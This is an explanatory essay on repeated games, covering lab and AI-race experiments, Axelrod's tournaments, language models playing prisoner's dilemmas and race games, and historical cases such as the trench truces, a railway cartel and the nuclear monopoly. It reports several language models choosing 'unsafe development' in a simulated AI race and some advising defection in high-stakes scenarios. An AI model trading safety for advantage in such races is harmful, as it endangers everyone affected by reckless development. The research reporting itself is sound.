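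In a laboratory experiment, McBride and Skaperdas had people choose between a guaranteed payoff from settlement and the uncertain outcome of a conflict, and varied the chance that the game would continue. People chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. The difference was clearest when compared with games that were sure to end after one round.

This supports the argument that patience can undermine peace when victory removes a rival for good. However, the experimenters fixed the cost of arms, so people could not avoid it by agreeing to disarm instead of fighting. Their only alternative to war was an armed truce, a less attractive form of cooperation than the mutual restraint in the common matrix.

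The result also depends on how destructive a fight is, as *The Costs of Conflict* points out. If a fight in the example destroyed three fifths of the prize instead of one fifth, each side would lose 30 points at the start, and fighting would be the better choice only if p exceeded 0.75.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people online to act as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

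The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. Players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race if they had chosen unsafe development. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

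Players also earned points in each round.

| | Other chooses safe | Other chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The stage game is what game theorists call Deadlock. Choosing unsafe always gives a player a higher payoff within a round, as defecting does in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both choose unsafe also do better, with 2 each, than two who both choose safe, who get 1 each. The players therefore have no reason to want mutual restraint.

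The prize and the risk can change that over the whole race. The next table gives the average total points, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, for players who make the same choice every round. The last row shows how often people actually chose unsafe from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
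| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Unsafe choices observed** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At 10 percent, the whole race is still Deadlock. At 60 and 90 percent, a choice between these two plans is a stag hunt. At 60 percent, staying safe is worthwhile only if a player is at least 68 percent sure that the rival will also stay safe, but at 90 percent a 3 percent chance is enough.

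Players who can vary their moves can also choose unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single unsafe move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Always choosing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once such plans are possible. When Fernández Domingos and Han added two versions of tit-for-tat, one opening with safe and the other with unsafe, the equilibria led to unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was for both players to open with safe and then copy each other.

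People chose safe at almost the same rate at 90 percent as at 60 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that safe choices would be more common at 90 percent. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, would help explain who chose unsafe, but they found no such link.

The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after seeing that people behaved differently from the original model. Unsafe play was more common in this version, but the comparison is weak because they collected its data at a different time and 69 percent of the players in its main analysis were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality, other characteristics and the influence of paired players on each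 other.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

Part of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other. If some pairs choose unsafe more often throughout, one player's moves will predict the other's even if neither is responding. The analysis the researchers planned in advance accounts for such differences. In that analysis, the rival's estimated influence on a player who had just chosen safe is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

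The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe. This result is statistically significant only if the analysis also includes the player's choice in the first round. Among people who had just chosen unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to do it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns establishes cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

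No lead in this race was decisive before the end. A player who fell behind could still answer unsafe play with unsafe play, and could catch up if the leader went back to playing safely. The risk of catastrophe fell only on the winner. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how people behave while they can still contest a lead. It does not test whether they would hold back if one side could permanently escape punishment, or if either side's recklessness endangered both.

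### From volunteers to states and firms

An experimenter can change p, the chance of another round, while keeping the payoffs fixed, which nobody can do with rival governments. Experiments can therefore show that a longer future encourages cooperation in one game and conflict in another, but they can't show which game governments or companies are playing. Volunteers are told their payoffs, whereas people who study AI disagree about what a lead would be worth and how long it would last.

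The sums at stake are also tiny. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, a student who defected on a cooperator gained about 1 to 11 cents. A player who trusts the wrong person loses little and soon meets somebody else, but a government that expected to lose its security for good might demand far more assurance. We can learn little about how leaders would treat a risk of catastrophe from how people treat the loss of a £2 prize.

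Rates of cooperation depend on who plays. When Bigoni and colleagues repeated an experiment with university staff instead of students, the staff cooperated less. So the direction of an effect found in many experiments is a better guide to other settings than any particular rate of cooperation. Even the direction may not hold when groups such as cabinets or company boards make decisions together.

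The clearest results come from people who have played the same game many times, but a race to advanced AI may happen only once. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race also had a single attempt, which may be why they responded so little to the level of risk. Newcomers to the repeated prisoner's dilemma similarly respond only weakly to p. Governments and companies have expert advisers and long experience of other rivalries, but no experience of this one. If they behave like newcomers, good incentives may not be enough to make them cooperate the first time.

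## Computer tournaments, from simple programs to language models

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) complained that nearly all the laboratory studies of his day observed people playing the prisoner's dilemma for the first time, so they couldn't show how well an experienced player would do. In 1979 he had invited specialists to write computer programs that would play the repeated game for them. Researchers now run similar contests with language models, AI systems that respond to written instructions.

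### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every opponent if the discount factor is high enough. The best reply to constant defection is to defect throughout, but with such a discount factor the best reply to the trigger strategy is to cooperate throughout. These replies already differ on the first move, which a player must make before learning anything about the opponent. A tournament can therefore show only which program does best against a particular set of opponents.

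Fourteen people from five disciplines entered the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were 5 for temptation, 3 for reward, 1 for punishment and 0 for the sucker, which give the same threshold of 0.5 as the common matrix. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and had the highest average score, 504 points a game. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points, and steady mutual defection 200.

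The entrants knew the number of rounds, so by backward induction their programs should always have defected. But the top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first, except perhaps in the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the other programs averaged 401.

Defecting first could backfire, as it did for a program called Joss. Joss played tit-for-tat but defected 10 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, its first unprovoked defection led the two programs to take turns retaliating, and after a second, both defected for the rest of the game. Joss won that game by 241 points to 236, but each program could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

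Being unforgiving also lowered a program's score. The trigger strategy was nice but came only seventh, because it never cooperated again once the other player had defected. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample, but nobody submitted it.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first. This time each game had a 0.346 percent chance of ending after each move. With games expected to last that long, a player does better to open with cooperation if there is even a 1 in 575 chance that the opponent uses the trigger strategy. Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

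Axelrod also asked how reciprocity could start among defectors. A few reciprocators who meet others only at random will fail, but a small cluster can succeed if its members meet each other often enough. With the payoffs in Skyrms's table, where p is 0.6, members of a small cluster do better than the defectors around them if more than about 29 percent of their games are with each other. At p = 0.9, 9 percent is enough. So a population can escape universal defection without two thirds of its members changing at once, if those who change meet each other often enough.

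### How much depended on the field

Tit-for-tat's first victory depended a good deal on the tournament's format. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the original scores to simulate a two-stage contest. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.) They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the winner of each group went on to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the time and another nice program won 30 percent. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent, so their success as a group depended far less on the format than tit-for-tat's did.

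Counting games won instead of points changes the ranking. Tit-for-tat comes last because it can never outscore its opponent, while Joss, which came twelfth on points, outscored most of its opponents. Rapoport and colleagues note that most sports tournaments count wins. But counting wins also changes the game, because two players who care only about beating each other gain nothing from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat's record is therefore weak evidence about a race in which only being ahead matters.

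The second tournament has held up better. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving code and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. They also point out that Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair, rather than ending games at random during play. The programs did not know these lengths.

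When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to the field, tit-for-tat remained the most frequent winner, but it lost its advantage in a field of 272 strategies. Strategies developed by automated training took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. The leaders cooperated with each other but appeared to exploit weaker opponents. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious or too clever. Knight and colleagues favour principles from later work, under which players should be a little envious, are free to be clever and should adapt to the field.

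### Errors and forgiveness

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they start taking turns retaliating, as happened after Joss's deliberate defection. A second accident can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If accidents keep happening, even rarely, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves over a long enough game, though rarer accidents mean this takes longer. Each player then averages (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5 points in the common matrix, instead of the 2 they would get from steady cooperation.

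Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two alternatives in the early 1990s. One, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it does so one third of the time, an accidental defection between two such players leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. But too much generosity invites exploitation. If g is the chance of forgiveness, a player who always defects gets 3 with probability g and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2g. Even a very patient player will therefore prefer to defect if g is above one half.

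The other alternative, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs and switches after either of the two lower ones. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, the strategy cooperates every other round and gets nothing in those rounds.

Forgiveness doesn't guarantee success in a mixed field. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves in the second tournament, Borufsen's program, which can break out of cycles of retaliation, finished ahead of tit-for-tat but only tenth overall. The winner cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, against an average of 65 percent for the field and 70 percent for tit-for-tat. Forgiveness helps players who would otherwise cooperate recover from errors, but a program that forgives everyone also forgives opponents who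 defect on purpose. The test was somewhat unfair to the original entrants, who might have written different programs if they had expected errors.

### Language models and the shadow of the future

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of this kind that included language models. Most began with two copies each of ten standard strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. After each of five phases, strategies with higher average scores gained copies at the expense of the others. Before every move, a model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end, and had to give its reasons and then choose.

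Payne and Alloui-Cros used Axelrod's payoffs. The table shows how often the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated. It also gives the minimum belief for Axelrod's payoffs, (1 − p)/(3p − 1).

| Chance of ending after each round | Minimum belief | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.20 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | None is enough | 2% | 96% |

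Cooperation is an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the third, where p is only 0.25. Google's model defected almost every time there. OpenAI's model shifted to what Payne and Alloui-Cros call unconditional cooperation, although it retaliated five times after being exploited. OpenAI's model had died out by the third phase, and Google's ended with 16 of the 24 places.

This is a clear difference between two models, but not a general finding about their makers. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, as well as the older pair in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a separate contest with a 10 percent chance of ending, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which has also been replaced, was the most forgiving of three models. It cooperated 63 percent of the time after being exploited, compared with 47 percent for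 GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked whether such play amounts to a sensible strategy. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is still current. They asked each model for its first move and for its reply to each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times each, instead of watching a few games, so they could calculate how a model would do against any opponent.

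All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them always defected after being exploited. All five strategies were equilibria in a game that never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were equilibria when the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round.

Claude's strategy, known as Forgiver, shows why such a small change matters. It defects once after being exploited, but cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. An opponent who always defects therefore gets payoffs of 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. These average 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so any discounting makes constant defection more profitable. One round of retaliation is not enough to deter such an opponent, as with the temporary punishments in the folk theorem.

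Pal and colleagues then told the models that the chance of ending was 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent. As expected, Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the chance rose, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of the four levels, so both could still be exploited. Claude used Forgiver throughout. Llama always used the trigger strategy, which is an equilibrium at these payoffs whenever the chance of ending is 50 percent or less, so it played well over the range tested without responding to the horizon.

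When the models played each other and knew there would be exactly ten rounds, four of them cooperated to the end. Only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Human volunteers have usually stopped cooperating by then.

Pal and colleagues also ran 15 tournaments between the strategies they had inferred. Claude's strategy won 12, even though a strategy that always defected could exploit it, because the other models' strategies rarely defected first. As in Axelrod's tournaments, a strategy's success depended on which others it played.

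### Language models in an AI race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the AI-race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. In the game, unsafe development is faster but puts a winner's earnings at risk. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from people. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano and three versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Flash-Lite. Five of the seven are small or fast versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models.

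In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent, but it often played differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, all of which occurred among people. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of these patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

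The best predictor of unsafe choices also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's previous move. For GPT-5-nano, it was how far ahead or behind the model was. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. The researchers did not assign positions at random, so other differences between leaders and followers may have contributed to these gaps.

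Every race used the same rule for ending, so these results don't show how the models would respond to a longer or shorter future.

### Wording, memory and stated reasons

Adding one sentence to the instructions can change a model's strategy. When Pal and colleagues added "Try to get more points than the other agent", which suggests a different goal, four of their five models defected in every situation. But "Maximize your own number of points" also made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, even though the original instructions already implied that goal. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally.

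Even arbitrary labels can affect how a model plays. Pham and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the AI-race game with the letters P and Q in place of "safe" and "unsafe". Its play varied with the story told around the game when P meant safe, but not when Q did. The same model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. These errors show that a model can produce plausible moves without following the game. They don't show that the seven models compared with people misunderstood it, because Qwen was not one of them.

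Models may also play well because they are familiar with game theory. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorized answers less useful. Yet one of Gemini's explanations cited tit-for-tat's success in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the literature evidently influenced some choices. Pal and colleagues removed the game's name and called the moves L and R, but at first kept Axelrod's well-known payoffs. When they varied the payoffs, most of the models cooperated less as the payoffs became less favorable to cooperation. Recalling a single textbook example would not produce that pattern, though a model might have learned the general rule from the same books.

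Payne and Alloui-Cros believe that the models' written reasons helped determine their moves. When a match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, nearly all of Gemini's sampled explanations mentioned the time horizon, compared with three out of ten for OpenAI's model. In a rare case where Gemini cooperated, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33. In one explanation, OpenAI's model noted the 75 percent chance and then cooperated to "foster trust".

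The Gemini error suggests that the written reasoning influenced the move, because the mistaken number would justify the unusual choice. But a model might also write an explanation that fits a move it was already likely to make. A better test would be to alter the explanation and check whether the move changes. Models can also cooperate conditionally without writing out their reasons. Pal and colleagues told their models to give no explanation, and GPT-4o still played the trigger strategy.

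### Models as advisers and agents

These findings would matter most if rival governments or companies asked AI systems for advice or let them act on their behalf. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes decisions, each made only once. In one, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

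Across 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the share of choices that were best for both sides together ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. A low score isn't necessarily an error, since an adviser who serves only one side should recommend defection in a single round. Low cooperation is harder to explain in the stag hunts, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31 percent of them, compared with 59 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 also cooperated less often in the stag hunts, at 70 percent. Two rivals with the same interests could therefore receive opposite advice if they consulted different models, and some models might advise against cooperating even when assurance would be enough to make it work.

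If AI agents made the moves, their developers could use Pal and colleagues' method to estimate how often an agent reciprocates. A rival could then compare that estimate with how confident it must be of reciprocation for cooperation to be worthwhile. But the estimate would hold only for the instructions tested, and the rival would need to know that nobody had privately added a line such as "Think about winning". Developers could also test in advance whether their agents recover from accidental defections and whether the agents keep track of a changing race.

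These results don't show how governments or firms behave. The researchers chose the payoffs, and the models had no security or revenue to lose. A cabinet or company board would decide what counts as winning, what to tell its agent and whether to follow the agent's advice, and a model's willingness to cooperate for points is weak evidence of how it would make those decisions.

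## The historical record

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the players their payoffs or the chance of another round, so historians have to infer both from what people did and wrote. Four cases are useful because the players' expected future, or the chance of a lasting advantage, varied: the informal truces of the First World War, an American railway cartel, the American nuclear monopoly and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These cases can't show how often cooperation lasts, because scholars return to them for their striking events, and rivalries in which nobody tried restraint leave little to write about.

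### Truces in the trenches

On quiet parts of the Western Front, enemy soldiers often avoided killing each other, against orders. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system in 1980 using the diaries, letters and memoirs of men in nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. Axelrod then used Ashworth's material to argue that the soldiers were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

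In Axelrod's account, the players were battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards. Defecting meant shooting to kill, and cooperating meant shooting to miss. Weakening the enemy would make a battalion safer if its generals later ordered a major battle, whether or not the enemy was also shooting to kill. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. Their generals did not, because the Allies expected Germany to run out of men first and so counted equal losses as progress.

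The war's first months were mobile and very bloody. Once the lines settled, the same units faced each other day after day, and restraint began around mealtimes and in weather too bad for fighting. Officers soon court-martialled men who arranged truces by shouting or signalling, so soldiers came to rely on unspoken ones. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, truces lasted from a few minutes to several months. Battalions rotated about every eight days, but the departing men explained the local understandings to their replacements. Soldiers could therefore expect dealings across a given stretch of trench to continue beyond any one battalion's stay.

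Soldiers could see and hear a defection at once, and they often answered it two or three times over. If both sides had always answered threefold, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests that exchanges died out because the side that had started one usually didn't escalate again, and because many shots missed. Between defections, soldiers showed the other side what they could do. German snipers, for example, fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it.

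Headquarters struggled to stop this, since a senior officer couldn't easily tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol. In Axelrod's view, raids finally broke the system. A raid was an attack on the enemy's trenches by 10 to 200 men. A battalion could not fake one, because a successful raid produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Headquarters also decided how heavily to retaliate, so exchanges no longer died down.

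The raids took the choice of strategy away from the people who had been cooperating. They did not shorten the shadow of the future, because the two sides expected to face each other for as long as before. Superiors could likewise override an understanding between two companies' engineers, or two governments' scientists, if they wanted something else.

### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

In *Methodology as ideology*, Gelman (2008) argues that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma. On this reading of Ashworth's evidence, holding fire made a soldier immediately safer, and commanders had to manipulate the situation to get anyone to shoot. In a later post on Good Authority, Gelman credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. If holding fire was the better choice whatever the enemy did, the truces can be explained without the shadow of the future.

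Some of the soldiers' own accounts support Axelrod's reading. One soldier wrote in 1916 that shelling the enemy's ration wagons would be child's play, but he held back because he expected the enemy to stop his own side's rations in return. Artillerymen were much harder to hit and had less reason to hold back, so the infantry gave them delicacies and asked them not to start trouble. However, retaliation could come within minutes, which left a defector little to gain. This makes the two readings similar, and there is no record of the soldiers' payoffs that could settle which is right.

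*Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) raises a broader objection. It cites Ashworth's estimate that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. Opposing units were in prolonged contact along the rest of the front too, so contact was not enough to produce a truce. A game theorist can reply that mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but that doesn't explain why some sectors had truces and others didn't. Ashworth explains the difference by the type of unit. Truces arose overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives. Many truces also broke down for reasons other than raids, such as tunnelling beneath enemy trenches or friction between front-line troops and the rest of their own army.

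Tit-for-tat fits the details of the truces only loosely. Two players who follow it without error never defect, yet breaches were common. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, similarly objects that attacks and retaliation recurred without escalating. A forgiving strategy in a game with errors would fit better, but Northcott and Alexandrova found that nobody had tried to model the truces with the improved theory developed since Axelrod's book.

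Cooperation also changed what the soldiers wanted, as Axelrod recognizes. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto the parapet to apologize, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. When raids began to kill friends, soldiers felt obliged to avenge them. A model with fixed payoffs leaves out both this concern for the enemy and this duty of revenge. The truces are good evidence that enemies can work out reciprocity without a contract or a common authority, but much weaker evidence that the prisoner's dilemma explains when they will do so.

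### A railway cartel

Economists have better data on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel that set the price of carrying grain by rail from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Cooperation meant keeping prices high, at the expense of the people who shipped and ate the grain. The cartel was legal, and its three original members were the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. Ellison (2022) explains in *Dynamic Competition* that railways had enormous fixed costs, which they could not recover if competition drove rates down to the cost of running one more train.

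A railway defected by secretly charging less than the official rate, and the punishment was a price war. Albert Fink, the consultant who ran the cartel, could not observe the secret discounts, but he could pay people to stand outside the rail yards and count the cars leaving Chicago. Each company had a share of the traffic, and Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Deterministic Demand Cycles in Cartel Price Data* describes an arrangement for settling up when a company carried more or less than its share. The trade press printed the tonnages every week, so members could quickly see that a rival had gained traffic, but not whether it had cheated or been lucky.

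Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether these price wars were real changes in behavior or just the effect of changing demand and costs. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain more cheaply than trains, but ice closed the route for several months each year. Demand for rail transport therefore rose and fell for a reason unrelated to how the railways treated each other, which let Porter separate the effect of demand on prices from the effect of collusion.

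Porter rejected the hypothesis that the railways behaved the same way throughout. Ellison reports estimates that the rate averaged 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents during price wars. The first price war began with a fall from 35 cents to 16, and the cost of hauling grain is unlikely to have halved in a week.

Porter inferred the price wars from prices and quantities, so other records are a useful check. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated Porter's calculation and estimated that the cartel was in a price war in 25 percent of weeks. Using an 1893 Senate report, they also found that the cartel's rate departed from the one recommended for all railways in 23 percent of weeks. The two measures gave similar totals for each year. Press reports of cheating were a much poorer match, covering 38 percent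 of weeks.

In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) asked whether the price wars worked as punishments. Their timing seems to fit the temporary punishments in the folk theorem. Cooperation continued into the next week about 97 percent of the time, and price wars did so about 93 percent of the time, so on average about 38 weeks of cooperation alternated with about 14 weeks of price war. Cooperation was also profitable. If price-war rates just covered costs, the markup in cooperative weeks was about 85 percent of the markup a monopolist would have charged.

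The evidence about what set off the wars is weaker. The theory of price wars with noisy signals predicts that wars should follow events that look like cheating. Ellison found some sign that they began after one railway took an unusually large share of the traffic, but the effect was small. A railway that gained an extra 10 percent of the market by cheating would have raised the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable. Perhaps Fink was too slow to punish cheating, which would fit the signs of secret price cuts that Ellison found, or perhaps he responded to something that the data do not record. With only eight to eleven price wars to study, it is hard to distinguish these explanations statistically. Mariuzzo and Walsh attribute the wars to unexpected movements in New York grain prices rather than to unusual market shares.

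Some price wars may have been a form of bargaining rather than punishment. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, studied American bromine producers from 1885 to 1914. Some of their price wars resulted from the difficulty of detecting cheating, but these were fairly mild. In the more severe ones, firms were trying to force a renegotiation of the cartel's terms. So cooperation can break down because the parties are fighting over which agreement to have, as in Fearon's account of the 1950s arms race.

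The closest thing to a test of the shadow of the future came each spring, when the ice melted and the railways lost traffic to ships. As the thaw approached, the railways had less future profit to lose from a price war. In *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, Lobato and Walsh use a simplified model to show that a cartel which foresees a large and lasting fall in demand cannot sustain the full monopoly price until the fall comes. They also found that the cartel cut its rates as the thaw approached. Mariuzzo and Walsh found the same pattern in markups after allowing for current demand.

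This agrees with the theory, but buyers could have produced the same pattern. New York merchants stored grain for the winter, and when cheap shipping was only a few weeks away, they could credibly refuse to pay a high rail rate. Mariuzzo and Walsh mention this possibility. Ellison found little sign that predictable changes in demand affected pricing.

The cartel became less stable over time. By Porter's estimates, as Mariuzzo and Walsh reproduce them, price wars took up none of 1880 but 45 of the 104 weeks in 1884 and 1885. By then new lines had opened and another railway, the Chicago and Atlantic, had entered the market. In 1887 Congress made such cartels illegal. The railways had cooperated for most of six years even though cheating was tempting and partly hidden. None of them could have gained a permanent lead over the others through a few weeks of secret discounts.

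### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, by contrast, the United States held something like a decisive lead. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American defection would have meant attacking the Soviet Union while it had no bombs, or threatening to attack unless it accepted American terms. Soviet defection meant building a bomb in secret, which Stalin made an urgent priority in August 1945.

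The United States and the Soviet Union discussed mutual restraint. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activities, and that no country be able to veto penalties for violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government asked the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed.

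Several prominent people wanted to use the American lead in atomic weapons before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, favored threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, urged the West to press its demands before the Soviets had the bomb. These arguments reflected the commitment problem facing a state whose advantage will not last.

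President Truman never adopted such a policy, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with atomic weapons. One reason was that the American lead was less useful than it looked. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and crews had to assemble each one before use. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender.

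The American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin obedient, either. He blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, and the Americans flew in supplies instead of forcing the roads open. They also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

Moral and political objections mattered too. In April 1950 the planning document NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't work. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for similar remarks soon afterwards. The American monopoly on the bomb had ended by then, but the Soviet Union still had few weapons, so some officials continued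 to argue for striking early.

Nobody knew how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. In 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that another country could catch up in three or four years, while Groves spoke of as many as twenty. On 20 September 1949, a Central Intelligence Agency memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier, and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The Americans' restraint may have been partly due to their bad forecasts, since a government that expects its lead to last for years feels little pressure to use it.

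The American nuclear monopoly offers some reassurance about decisive leads. For four years, the United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever built, and it did not use that weapon to disable its main rival. But the Americans were not holding back in return for Soviet restraint, and the Soviets were racing to catch up the whole time. The Soviet Union also never lost its power to punish, because its army could still reach Western Europe. If the Americans had had several hundred deliverable bombs in 1946 and accurate intelligence that the monopoly would end in three years, Groves and Russell might have won more support, though one case cannot show what Truman would have done.

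### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

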